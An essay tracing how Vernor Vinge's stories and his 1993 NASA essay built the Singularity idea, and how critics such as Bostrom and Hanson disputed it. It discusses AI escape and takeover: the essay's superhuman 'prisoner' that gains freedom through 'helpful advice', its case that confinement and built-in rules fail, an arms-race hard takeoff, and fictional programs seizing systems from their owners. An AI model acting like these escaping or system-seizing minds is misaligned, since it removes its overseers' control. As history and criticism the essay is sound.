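# Vernor Vinge's fiction and the Singularity idea, 1981–2006

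## How the idea grew out of Vinge's early stories, 1966–1986

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000. He argued that technology would soon produce minds greater than human, and he used "the Singularity" to mean both that event and the break in foreseeable history he expected to follow. His argument requires only that such minds outstrip ours and that people cannot understand or predict a world run by them. Nothing has to go to infinity, as the word "singularity" might suggest. The claim that such a world is unknowable came out of a problem he had writing stories, which he spent his first twenty years as an author working around.

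### Two forerunners

Vinge later credited two mathematicians with coming close to the idea before him. One was John von Neumann, who did founding work on game theory and computer design. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir published the year after his friend's death, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about "the ever accelerating progress of technology". Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function varies so wildly that it approaches no value, not even infinity, and both men would have known the term in that sense. Ulam paraphrased the exchange in a single sentence, so it is hard to be sure which of them supplied the word, though von Neumann usually gets the credit.

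The other forerunner was the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. Whether that led to Utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. His better-known version is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The first step is hard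 to fault, but each machine also has to make the next improvement come quickly, or the result is ordinary progress.

The remark that Ulam reported involves no thinking machine, only technology speeding up until life becomes unrecognisable. Good describes such a machine but does not treat what follows as beyond human understanding. Vinge's Singularity combines the machine Good described with the opaque future in von Neumann's remark, but this does not show that either man influenced him. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge said he looked at precursors in the early 1990s, while preparing an essay for NASA. By then he had been using the word for ten years. His own account of the idea's origin starts with a story he wrote about a chimpanzee.

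### The story nobody could write

The science fiction magazine *Analog* published Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" in March 1966. In the story, government researchers wire a chimpanzee named Norman Simmons to a computer memory and accidentally connect him to the government's main databank as well. He then flees. According to *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), an essay on the blog Ramshackle Vampire, Vinge's younger sister talked him out of a half-baked story about a person with computer-enhanced intelligence and into the one about the ape. Her advice was good because a chimpanzee who gains a great deal of intelligence ends up close to the reader's level, which a writer can portray.

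Vinge never wrote the sequel about the first amplified human, which would have been the important story. He once tried something similar, but John W. Campbell, *Analog*'s editor, sent it back with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge described the rejection in a note on page 47 of his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987). He wrote that he had extrapolated a technology in a straightforward way and "found myself precipitated over an abyss". He added that writers meet the same problem whenever they consider intelligences greater than our own, and that when such intelligences really exist, history will have reached "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

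Campbell's point was about craft. He meant that an author cannot portray a mind better than the author's own. Vinge extended this to forecasting, which is a much broader claim, because someone who could never write out a genius's thoughts might still say something true about a town full of geniuses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, later took a narrower principle from the same note.

The note came out twenty-one years after the story and reuses wording from a 1983 column and a 1986 novel, so it is better evidence of how Vinge came to see the episode than of what he believed at the time. After the story, he kept returning to the theme. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry describes the heroine of his first novel, *Grimm's World* (1969), as a misfit because of her unprecedented intelligence, but she lives on a primitive planet, so the novel mostly avoids the difficulty.

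### *True Names*

The novella that made Vinge's reputation began with a joke. He told Kelly in *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview, that in 1978 or 1979 he was logged in to his university's small computer when a stranger began talking to him through a program called Talk. They chatted for a while, each trying to work out who the other was. Vinge finally excused himself by saying he was really a personality simulator. After disconnecting, he thought he had just lived a science fiction story.

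*True Names* appeared in 1981. Its hero, Roger Pollack, writes interactive novels in the woods of northern California. On the network he is Mr. Slippery, a member of the Coven, a band of expert hackers who meet in a shared imaginary world called the Other Plane. Pollack reaches it through five electrodes on his scalp. The link carries less data than a flat video picture, and the user's imagination supplies the missing detail. Vinge compares this to the way a sympathetic reader gets a complete scene from a few dozen words by a poor writer. The fantasy scenery works as an interface. When Pollack walks a line of stepping stones through a swamp, the stones stand for routines that carry him from one network to the next.

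Coven members hide their legal names, even from one another. Anyone who learns a hacker's "true name" can control him by threatening to expose him to the police. Erythrina, one of the ablest members, already has this power over a colleague, a life-insurance salesman from Peoria. At the start of the story, government agents learn Pollack's name and use it to make him help identify a member called the Mailman. If he refuses, he will lose his licence to use computers, in a society where ninety-eight percent of jobs involve them.

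The agents have reason to be afraid. A few departments of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still kept their main records on paper, and these did not match the computer records. In the older departments, the only ones where anybody could check directly, about thirty percent of the programs that make the government's decisions showed tampering. Yet the suspect, the Mailman, is oddly dull company and never talks in real time. A member types a message on a teleprinter in the Coven's hall, and an hour or a week later the machine prints a reply of up to several thousand words. For a long time the hackers take him for some clown with a cheap computer.

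Pollack and Erythrina beat the Mailman by absorbing so much of the world's computing power that for a few minutes they become more than human themselves. They then give the power back. In *True Risks?*, an essay on the novella and its readers, the historian Abbate highlights the line that describes Pollack's old self as "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become".

Erythrina works out what they destroyed only afterwards. About ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, had tried to automate the protection of computer systems. They wrote a kernel, a small core program meant to live inside larger systems and grow in power and awareness regardless of what its operators did. The managers cancelled the project. Erythrina guesses that somebody left a copy behind, and it grew over the years. The kernel was doing its job by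 taking over the System to protect it from everyone, including its owners.

The Mailman's delays had hidden the fact that it was a program, because Pollack and the others attributed them to an operator somewhere off the planet. Pollack is sure that no simulator could fool him for good, because a program turns repetitive if you talk to it for long enough. He also thinks that a program complex enough to be a person could not keep up with live conversation on the processors of his day. He may well be right on both counts, but the Mailman never attempted live conversation. It needed hours of processing for seconds of self-awareness, and it left everything urgent to ordinary programs. By Erythrina's estimate, the Mailman's programs had run for several years and had experienced fifteen or twenty hours of human-type awareness. If "several" means three to five, the Mailman thought between about 1,300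 and 2,900 times more slowly than a person. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) cites the story for the "farfetched possibility" of a human-level mind on weak hardware, if its builders are willing to give up speed.

Erythrina turns out to be an old woman in a Rhode Island tower block. She has had one stroke and expects another. On the Other Plane, one of her programs detects lapses in her attention and reloads her short-term memory from a thirty-second backup. She has also adapted the Mailman's kernel to accept any personality, and on each visit she transfers a little more of her own. When her body dies, the copy will go on, running as slowly as the Mailman until she designs faster processors. Pollack could probably still stop her, but he decides not to. The story ends as he reflects that every race must pass through a short period when the goodwill of one or two people decides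 whether it ends up enslaved or great, and supposes that after that everyone will have such powers.

Vinge only partly follows Campbell. He writes about amplified humans, but his hero, Pollack, is amplified for only minutes before returning to normal. Afterwards, Pollack no longer understands what he understood then, and he compares himself to a fish trying to picture how an airplane passenger feels. The reader shares this limited view and never has to see the world as the amplified Pollack did.

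Early readers of *True Names* took different things from it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in his afterword to the 1983 edition that the "ultimate risk" was designing goal-achieving programs that make themselves ever more powerful. Network people mostly cared about the names, and Kelly reported in the 1990s that many Net veterans traced their ideas on Net policy to the novella, especially on whether people could have privacy online and whether to tolerate anonymity. Tim May, a former Intel physicist, read it in 1986 and drew on the ideas it prompted when he wrote "The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto" two years later. He became a central figure on the Cypherpunks mailing list, whose members built and promoted tools for anonymous communication and encouraged newcomers to read the novella. May saw in the story a market society beyond the reach of governments. Abbate thinks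 he misread it, and her reading is plausible, because the Coven shows little respect for private property and power in the story goes to whoever has the hardware and the skill.

### The *Omni* column

The word "singularity" became important to Vinge's idea only after *True Names*. He told *Locus* that it came to him on a scientific panel in 1982. He realised that if people ever did get a machine equal to a human being, things would very soon be different, and the result would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us". He explained this in a piece of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and science fiction. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the piece as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

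Vinge wrote there that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own. He predicted that history would then go through a transition that nobody could see into, just as nobody can see into "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and that people would no longer be able to make sense of the world. Physicists' equations stop giving usable answers at the centre of a black hole, and Vinge expected forecasters' methods to fail in the same way. The comparison is about the limits of knowledge and does not require machines of infinite power.

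Vinge then wrote that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers" because it rules out realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future. He argued that an author who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. By this reasoning, the galactic empires that filled the magazines of Vinge's youth were unrealistic unless some disaster had first slowed technological progress.

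By Ulam's account, von Neumann has a better claim than Vinge to the term "singularity" but none to the intelligence explosion, which was Good's idea. Vinge tied the term to greater-than-human intelligence. He called von Neumann's notion "not quite the same thing". Von Neumann had technology in general advancing until the situation became unknowable, whereas for Vinge the fundamental reason was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human". Vinge is still often credited with coining the term. Noah Smith does so in *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, a tribute from the day after Vinge's death was announced, and credits von Neumann with imagining the intelligence explosion. Despite its title, *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) says only that Vinge's column was the first use of the term in its contemporary technological context. The Historical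 Dictionary of Science Fiction has found no earlier example of that sense, though its request for one is still open.

### Bobbles

*The Peace War* (1984) follows the column's approach. It is set in 2048, half a century after a collapse, under a regime that tries hard to stifle invention. Fifty years of suppression have delayed the Singularity, so the reader can easily follow the world of 2048.

The regime rules by using bobbles, impenetrable mirrored spheres that a generator can create around any piece of space. People use bobbles for decades without understanding them, and Walton (2009) says in *Murder in deep time* that the book is about the process of understanding. They eventually discover that time stops inside a bobble, so anyone inside comes out when it bursts without having aged, even if centuries have passed.

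In the sequel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), this makes the bobble a one-way time machine. People use bobbles for many reasons, and at some point in the twenty-third century everyone outside one disappears. The people inside emerge to find abandoned cities. Some of them, from different periods, band together and jump forward in stages to pick up those whose bobbles last longest, hoping to gather enough people for a community. Publishers Weekly's review of the first edition puts the story 50 million years in the future and the entire human population at about 300.

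Vinge can now write about both sides of the Singularity without showing it. His travellers left at different dates, so their equipment differs, and there is much resentment between "low-tech" and "high-tech" settlers. The differences grow faster as the departure dates approach the Singularity. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* gives the best example: early in the twenty-third century, one group of slightly superhuman people learns to distil antimatter directly from the sun, and only two years later another, slightly cleverer group finds that sort of project boring. Tunç Blumenthal left last, so he knows more about the final years than anyone else alive, but even he can describe only the accelerating progress he saw and cannot say what happened after he left.

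Some settlers think aliens invaded and killed everyone, while others blame ecological collapse or a nuclear war. After fifty million years, no physical evidence remains to decide between the theories, and each partly reflects the temperament of the person who holds it. Blumenthal and the space explorer Della Lu favour the explanation that nobody died. The passage that sets it out begins with two thousand years in which "almost every measure of progress showed exponential growth". People who extended those curves got predictions that looked absurd, such as vehicles faster than sound and men on the moon, but the predictions came true. By 2200 people could raise human intelligence. Within another fifty years or so, they could have reached any goal that anyone could state without contradiction. Beyond that there would still be goals and striving, "but not what we could understand". On this account,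 humanity went through "a Singularity" rather than an extinction.

The curves alone don't support this argument, because an exponential curve looks the same everywhere along its length and has no point where prediction should fail. The argument for a break depends on Vinge's claim about intelligence, which he calls "the basis of all progress" in the speech. Once people improve intelligence itself, the old trend is no guide. This applies Good's idea to the acceleration that von Neumann and Ulam had discussed. Vinge also closes a gap in the comparison with physics. Physicists can hope to replace a theory that breaks down with a better one, but Vinge says the new models needed here "are beyond our intelligence".

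Critics disagree about whether the novel settles the question. The *Introduction* to *Singularities* (2013), an academic study of science fiction and transhumanism, says that Vinge rules out the other theories one by one until only transcendence remains. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* agrees that he seems to favour transcendence but notes that he never says so outright. The more cautious reading fits the book better, because the event would hardly count as a Singularity if the survivors could prove what had become of everyone.

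They do solve a smaller mystery. Marta Korolev, one of the settlement's leaders, has died because somebody left her outside when the others bobbled forward together. She lived the rest of her life alone on an empty Earth, keeping a diary. Wil Brierson, a policeman whom a criminal had once bobbled into the far future, investigates her death and finds the crucial clue in the diary. Publishers Weekly called the mystery "a bust", but Walton rereads the book for Marta's diary. Brierson can solve the case because the killer had a motive that another human being can recognise, whereas he has no such motive to help him explain the missing billions.

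## The 1993 essay and the two space novels, 1992–1999

Vinge made the full argument for the Singularity in 1993 at Vision-21, a symposium at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Ohio on 30 and 31 March. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the organisers wanted to encourage thinking about space exploration over the next thousand years. Vinge, one of four keynote speakers, said that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended".

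His essay for the symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argues that greater-than-human minds are close, that they will speed progress beyond our control, and that nobody can prevent this or safely contain the result. Some steps in this argument are much stronger than others.

### From faster computers to a runaway

Vinge gives four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people. A large network and its users might "wake up" as a single intelligence. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Having four routes adds to Vinge's confidence, since only one has to work. But the first three all depend on better computer hardware, so they could easily fail together.

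Vinge also based his date largely on hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. He predicted that the event would happen within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The abstract's "within thirty years" points to 2023, but it refers to having the technological means, whereas the range refers to the event itself.

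Vinge describes a workshop in August 1992 at which most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's computing power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it takes about fifteen years to make up a factor of a thousand and about fifty to make up ten billion. Even a huge error in estimating the brain's computing power would therefore move the date by only a few decades, as long as the trend lasts.

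The hardware trend doesn't measure progress in software, and Vinge had no similar curve for that. He expected developing the software to involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than a human brain.

Vinge explained the runaway by comparing how animals, people and machines solve problems. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, in which "the world acts as its own simulator" and bad solutions die out. People can try out a course of action in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far ahead of us as we are of the animals. They could also design even more intelligent machines in even less time, which is the intelligence explosion that Good described. Vinge expected developments that people had thought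 were a million years away to arrive in the next century.

The comparison is a good reason to expect faster progress, but it can't be used to work out how much faster. A simulation helps only if its builders already know enough about what they are simulating. To learn more, they often have to run an experiment, and thinking faster does not speed up the growth of cells.

### Bans, confinement and rules

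Vinge next argues that if the Singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so anyone who forbids the research only ensures that someone else does it first. He thinks this would hold even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

This is a strong argument against a ban by one country. It is weaker against a ban that all the main competitors accept, because the ban's success would depend on whether each could check that the others were complying, which Vinge doesn't discuss. A government that expected the machine to turn on its makers would also have less reason to want to build it first.

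Eric Drexler, who wrote about nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986), had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines, physically or by rules, and examine their results before using them. Vinge rejects both kinds of confinement. He argues against physical confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. Over years of subjective time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

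At that ratio, one year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters, which partly weakens Vinge's argument. Half a minute is hardly long enough for the masters to read the advice, let alone follow it. The prisoner has plenty of time to plan each message but learns about the masters only at their pace, and they can stop reading whenever they like. The argument works better if the masters need what the prisoner knows, as Drexler's would. They would have built the machine for its advice, and the most valuable advice would often be the hardest to check. That makes a useful prisoner dangerous, but it doesn't establish Vinge's conclusion that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

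The other method is to build rules into the machine's mind, like the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge thinks that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. This assumes that safety always reduces ability. Safety may sometimes increase it, since an owner can give more work to a reliable machine than to a cleverer but less reliable one. Even where rules reduce ability, the loss has to be large enough to affect who wins. Vinge's argument is most convincing when applied to rivals who would accept a high risk of disaster for a small lead.

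### Running a dog's mind faster

The prisoner in the house has what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, a humanlike mind that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity would mean a qualitatively better mind. Vinge imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He clearly expects the answer to be no, though he allows that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result. He says that most speculation about superintelligence is only about the weak kind, but that the strong kind is the better guide to life after the Singularity.

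The dog example shows that speed can't make up for every kind of limit, but it doesn't show that there is a level of understanding people could never reach by thinking for longer. Several of Vinge's later critics disputed that there is such a level.

Vinge thought the era after the Singularity could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, but he said it might not be the scariest. He drew an analogy with the different ways people treat animals, and suggested that superhuman minds would still use minds of about human ability as parts of devices or of larger minds. Some of these minds might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like people, except for a one-sided "dedication" that would put a person of our time in a mental hospital. These minds might be the closest thing to human beings still around.

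Even the best outcome, in which people become their own successors and can live as long as they like, troubles Vinge. A mind that never grew would look like "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, so an immortal would have to keep growing, and might end up with little fellow feeling for the person it had once been. He also expects strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves and to change size to suit the problem. He concludes that our ideas of good and evil don't fit such a world, because they assume separate, unchanging minds that communicate through narrow channels like speech.

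### How fast, and who is racing

Vinge thought nobody could stop the Singularity, but he believed people might influence how it began. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), the essay's reprint in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*, includes notes he added in 2003. In them he said that planning might make a difference only if the change came slowly enough. In a hard takeoff, the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, while a soft takeoff lasts decades, perhaps more than a century, and leaves time for thought and experiment.

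Vinge's worst case is a hard takeoff arising from an arms race between two states, each with its own "manhattan project" for superhuman power. Decades' worth of spying might take place in the last few hours, and people might surrender all control to "some very destructive goals". He had already sketched this in 1998, in replies to commentators on his idea. In that version, each side believes that whoever reaches superintelligence first will win the final victory, and takes "very big chances" at the end. He thought it might be "a real extinction event". His argument about rules makes the scenario much more convincing, since each side has the most reason to drop its precautions when it most needs them.

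His definitions of hard and soft takeoffs varied somewhat. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) puts a hard takeoff at perhaps less than a hundred hours and a soft one at years. A three-year transition would be soft by the 2005 definition but neither hard nor soft by the 2003 one. He was more consistent in preferring a slow transition. In 1998 he hoped for one, though he expected a very fast transition, and in 2005 he said that a hard takeoff might be "beyond any rational planning". At a talk in 2007, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007), he answered "About four hours" when somebody asked how long AIs would be smart enough to exterminate us but not yet wise enough to keep us around.

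### *A Fire Upon the Deep*

If Vinge was right, honest stories about the far future had to be about minds no author could portray. In his 2003 notes he says science fiction writers have "a bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or for keeping them at a safe distance from the plot. His own tricks in the 1980s were war, suppression and bobbles. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, published in April 1992, a year before the NASA symposium, he let superhuman minds exist but made the laws of physics keep them at a distance. He told the magazine SFmag in 2012 that he had wanted a cosmology for stories "that did not need to confront the Technological Singularity directly".

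The novel divides the galaxy into four concentric regions, the Zones of Thought, and each Zone limits how intelligent anything inside it can be. In the Unthinking Depths, around the galactic core, nothing can think at a human level. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where people can think but can't build truly intelligent machines or travel faster than light. Both become possible further out, in the Beyond, where many civilisations trade and quarrel over a shared network. Outside that is the Transcend, home of godlike superintelligences called the Powers. Ships' automation begins to fail as they travel inwards, and a crew that strayed into the Depths would lose the intelligence needed to fly out.

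A civilisation that goes through its own Singularity moves out to the Transcend, where its concerns mean little to those it leaves behind. This lets Vinge put ordinary heroes and gods in the same galaxy. In a 2009 interview with Norwescon, a science fiction convention, he called the Zones "just a fiction to make these stories possible". In the 1998 replies he described them as a "playing field" on which he could try out different ideas about superhumans. Walton (2011), in *A Finite Future*, thinks belief in the Singularity is "completely kooky" but credits it with inspiring "one of the coolest universes ever", much as a strict verse form can push a poet to a good line.

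Campbell's objection still applied whenever a Power came close to the story. The novel opens: "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* plausibly takes this as Vinge wondering aloud how to narrate a story in which some of the characters are post-Singularity minds. He mostly portrays the Powers by showing what they do to everyone else. The characters don't know whether somebody made the Zones. In 1998 Vinge gave the Zones as an example of a superhuman creation that people might take for "just another force of nature".

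Researchers from Straumli Realm, a human civilisation in the Beyond, set up a laboratory just inside the Transcend to investigate a buried archive, which SuperSummary's study guide to *A Fire Upon the Deep* describes as five billion years old. They follow instructions in the archive and wake a malign Power, later known as the Blight. It gradually takes control of the laboratory, and the researchers recognise the danger so late that only one of their two ships escapes. The Blight then takes over Straumli Realm and other civilisations, including the minds of their inhabitants, and spreads propaganda across the network. It also kills another Power, Old One. The Blight can control every member of a plant-like species, the Skroderiders, and the heroes already have two Skroderiders in their crew when they learn this.

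The archive resembles the prisoner in Vinge's essay. It can do nothing until somebody acts on its advice, and the advice is attractive enough that clever people act on it. This comparison is an interpretation, since Vinge does not make it in the essay, but it strengthens the weakest part of his argument about confinement. The archive can wait until somebody wants what it contains, so it does not need to outthink its keepers at a million times their speed.

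The ship that escaped carries a Countermeasure, which came out of the same process that woke the Blight. The ship lands on a world of doglike creatures called Tines, who have roughly medieval technology. Each Tine is a small pack that shares one mind, and a pack that gains or loses a member becomes a somewhat different person. The Tines are a good introduction to the merging and dividing minds of the 1993 essay because a pack is only about as intelligent as a human, so readers can follow its thoughts.

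Pham Nuwen, whom Old One rebuilt from remains in a wrecked ship to act as its agent, finally sets off the Countermeasure. It pushes the Slow Zone outwards by thousands of light years, over the Blight and over thousands of civilisations whose technology then stops working. Pham and trillions of others die. EBSCO's summary understates this loss when it describes the galaxy as saved but a piece of high civilisation as having "been set back for some period of time". The victory may not be final, since SF Encyclopedia describes the Blight as still a threat in the sequel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011). The novel is as pessimistic as the essay about controlling a superhuman mind, since Pham has to change the physics the Blight runs on, using a device no human designed, rather than confine it or give it rules.

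### *A Deepness in the Sky*

Vinge's next novel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), takes place about 30,000 years earlier and entirely in the Slow Zone. The characters don't know that the Zones exist, and have found only that thinking machines are impossible. Vinge told Salon, in *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* (1999), that he was showing what things would be like "if the technological optimists are not right" and "very large software problems can't be solved". In his 1998 replies he had said that technical progress in the Slow Zone stories levels off within a few hundred years, and that people later look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams". He had not changed his mind about the real future, and in both of his 2005 talks he still called the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

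Vinge took seriously the possibility that there would be no Singularity. In his 2003 notes, he wrote that the 1993 essay had missed the strongest argument against one, which is that people might have enough hardware and still be unable to organise it into anything superhuman. He expressed this argument in a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the rule that the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount, so exponential progress in hardware would give only linear progress in what computers can do. In 1998 Vinge admitted that the rule was "a bungle", because he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software.

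In his 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge explained how hardware progress might stall as well. In his scenario, large software projects fail, so customers stop wanting more powerful machines that nobody can use properly. Manufacturers slow down, and research into new materials stagnates, partly for lack of better computers. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, would then break down well before reaching any physical limit.

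In the novel this happened thousands of years ago. The Qeng Ho, a culture of interstellar traders, have kept nearly every program anyone ever wrote, each built on older ones. Their "programmer-archaeologists" rarely write anything from scratch. Instead, they find an old program that almost does the job and work around its bugs. Qeng Ho clocks appear to count seconds from the first moon landing, but the small program at their lowest layer actually counts from some months later, the zero point of an early computer operating system.

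In 1993 Vinge had written that people might see the end of progress as a golden age, but in the novel civilisations on single planets repeatedly collapse and rebuild. The traders, who spend long voyages in cold sleep, find customers at different stages of the cycle. In the 2007 talk Vinge cited the book for this pattern, which he called the Wheel of Time and thought much more plausible than a lasting golden age. Pham Nuwen, here in his first life, has dreamed of ending the cycle with an interstellar empire. Walton points out that most of the other human characters are content with the technology they have.

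The Emergents, a rival human culture, have found a cruel way round the limit on software. They and the Qeng Ho send fleets to a planet of spider-like aliens, and the Emergents win the fight that follows but lose too many ships to go home. While they wait for the Spiders to develop the industry needed for repairs, they put many of their captives into a condition called Focus. They infect a person with a virus, then use a device like an MRI scanner to make it release toxins in chosen parts of the brain. The victim becomes obsessed with a single speciality and extremely good at it. With enough Focused people, the Emergents can do work that no program in the Slow Zone could. Pham is tempted because Focus might make his empire possible, but he gives up the idea when he understands what it does to its victims.

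The Focused are very like the "dedicated" minds of the 1993 essay, human in ability but good for one job. This comparison is also an interpretation. When Vinge returned to that fear in *Talk for USENIX'05* (Vinge, 2005), he illustrated it with a different story, "The Cookie Monster". He did mention *A Deepness in the Sky* in the talk, but as an example of progress levelling off and as a story that touches on ubiquitous law enforcement. An important difference is that in the essay, superhuman minds would use lesser ones, while in the novel humans use other humans. If the comparison is fair, one of the worst outcomes of the Singularity can also occur in a civilization that never reaches it.

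The Spiders make a related mistake. As Walton notes, they think the Focused are AIs in revolt, a natural guess for a species in the middle of its own technological explosion that hasn't yet reached the limits. They also readily accept antigravity, and they are right to, because their planet holds a material that seems to come from the Beyond. The humans never work out where it came from. At the end of the book, Pham decides to look for its source near the centre of the galaxy, and readers of the earlier novel know that he is heading for the Unthinking Depths.

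## How Extropians and Yudkowsky took up and disputed the idea, 1996 onwards

In September 1998, some months before *A Deepness in the Sky* appeared, Vinge answered thirteen written comments on the Singularity. The economist Robin Hanson had asked for them because he thought conversations about the idea wandered too much to examine it properly. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people he invited. I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec were among them but did not comment. After Vinge replied, the argument continued for two weeks on the email list of the Extropians, a movement around the philosopher Max More that hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The list was a main forum for debate about the Singularity.

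Unlike the audiences Vinge was used to, Hanson's commentators mostly accepted that a machine could equal a person. They objected most often to Vinge's claim that a world run by superhuman minds would be unknowable.

### Goldfish, butterflies and park benches

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people were using "the singularity" to mean at least three things: extremely fast progress, the arrival of superintelligence, and a point beyond which nobody can predict anything. Vinge seemed to believe in all three. Bostrom doubted the last and thought it did harm, because people who believed it would have no reason to try to steer events towards a good outcome.

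Bostrom thought people could predict a good deal about a superintelligence. It would probably spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light. If there were several rivals, economic reasoning would explain some of their behavior. Most importantly, people would create the first superintelligence and could influence its values. It would then have the power to make the world fit those values, so anyone who knew what they were would know roughly where the world was heading. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could plausibly have the sole purpose of turning the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one.

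The argument depends on the makers giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom accepted that they might fail, though he thought it would take a serious mistake. If they failed, a forecaster would no longer know the machine's values, and most of the forecast would lose its basis.

Hanson disputed a comparison Vinge liked to use, that superhuman minds are as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish. He argued that goldfish don't understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People have general language and a growing science of minds, so somebody could explain an unfamiliar kind of mind to them, even if it took a long time. Groups of people also already understand things that no single member does. Hal Finney, a regular on the list, thought even insects understood people better than the comparison suggests. He reasoned that a butterfly knows nothing about collectors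 but flees from large animals, which is a fairly good theory of human behaviour for a butterfly to have.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition was still that the strong form of his claim was right, but he was ready to defend a milder form, that superhuman intelligence would bring kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also described a superhuman that people might partly understand. Its conscious part could be no cleverer than a person, while a huge unconscious part sorted and connected information for it. From the outside, it would look like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

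Hanson's objection works against the goldfish comparison but is much weaker against the milder claim. Someone can understand in general terms how a mind works without having any idea what it will invent next, and a forecaster needs to know about the inventions.

Vinge conceded more to the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argued that a prediction can be useful without being certain, and that we can at least rule out some futures. Relativity makes it very unlikely that any mind, however clever, will send signals faster than light. Physicists noticed only in 1982 that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states, although the facts behind the proof had been known since the 1920s. Vinge agreed that some clearly stated goals are unattainable, which was a retreat from the speech about the Singularity in *Marooned in Realtime*.

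### Would progress run away?

The critics also doubted that the change would be sudden. Yudkowsky had given a very simple version of the runaway in his 1996 web essay "Staring into the Singularity". Computers were doubling in speed about every two years. If computers as able as people took over designing computers, they would need two years for the next doubling. They would then think twice as fast, so the doubling after that would take a year, the next six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4, computing power would become infinite after four years.

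Yudkowsky said on the list that he had meant the scenario as an illustration. It is useful because it makes clear the main assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last. Hanson thought this was wrong, because people make the easy improvements first. If each doubling took twice as much thought as the one before, designers who were twice as fast would still need two years for it, and computers would keep improving exponentially, as they had all along, instead of running away.

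Hanson had some evidence for this. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's Law, so the engineers' tasks had apparently become harder at about the same rate. He also argued that a single gain in intelligence gives the economy a single jump in output, after which there is no particular reason for growth to stay faster. But all this evidence comes from a period when people still did the most difficult parts of the design work at human speed, so it can't show whether a runaway would follow once machines do those parts too.

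Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He was sure that human-level AI would arrive but saw no reason why much greater intelligence should quickly follow. Cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and hadn't yet worked out how to raise it. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for experimental results, find money, and get slower people and companies to cooperate. He thought very large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

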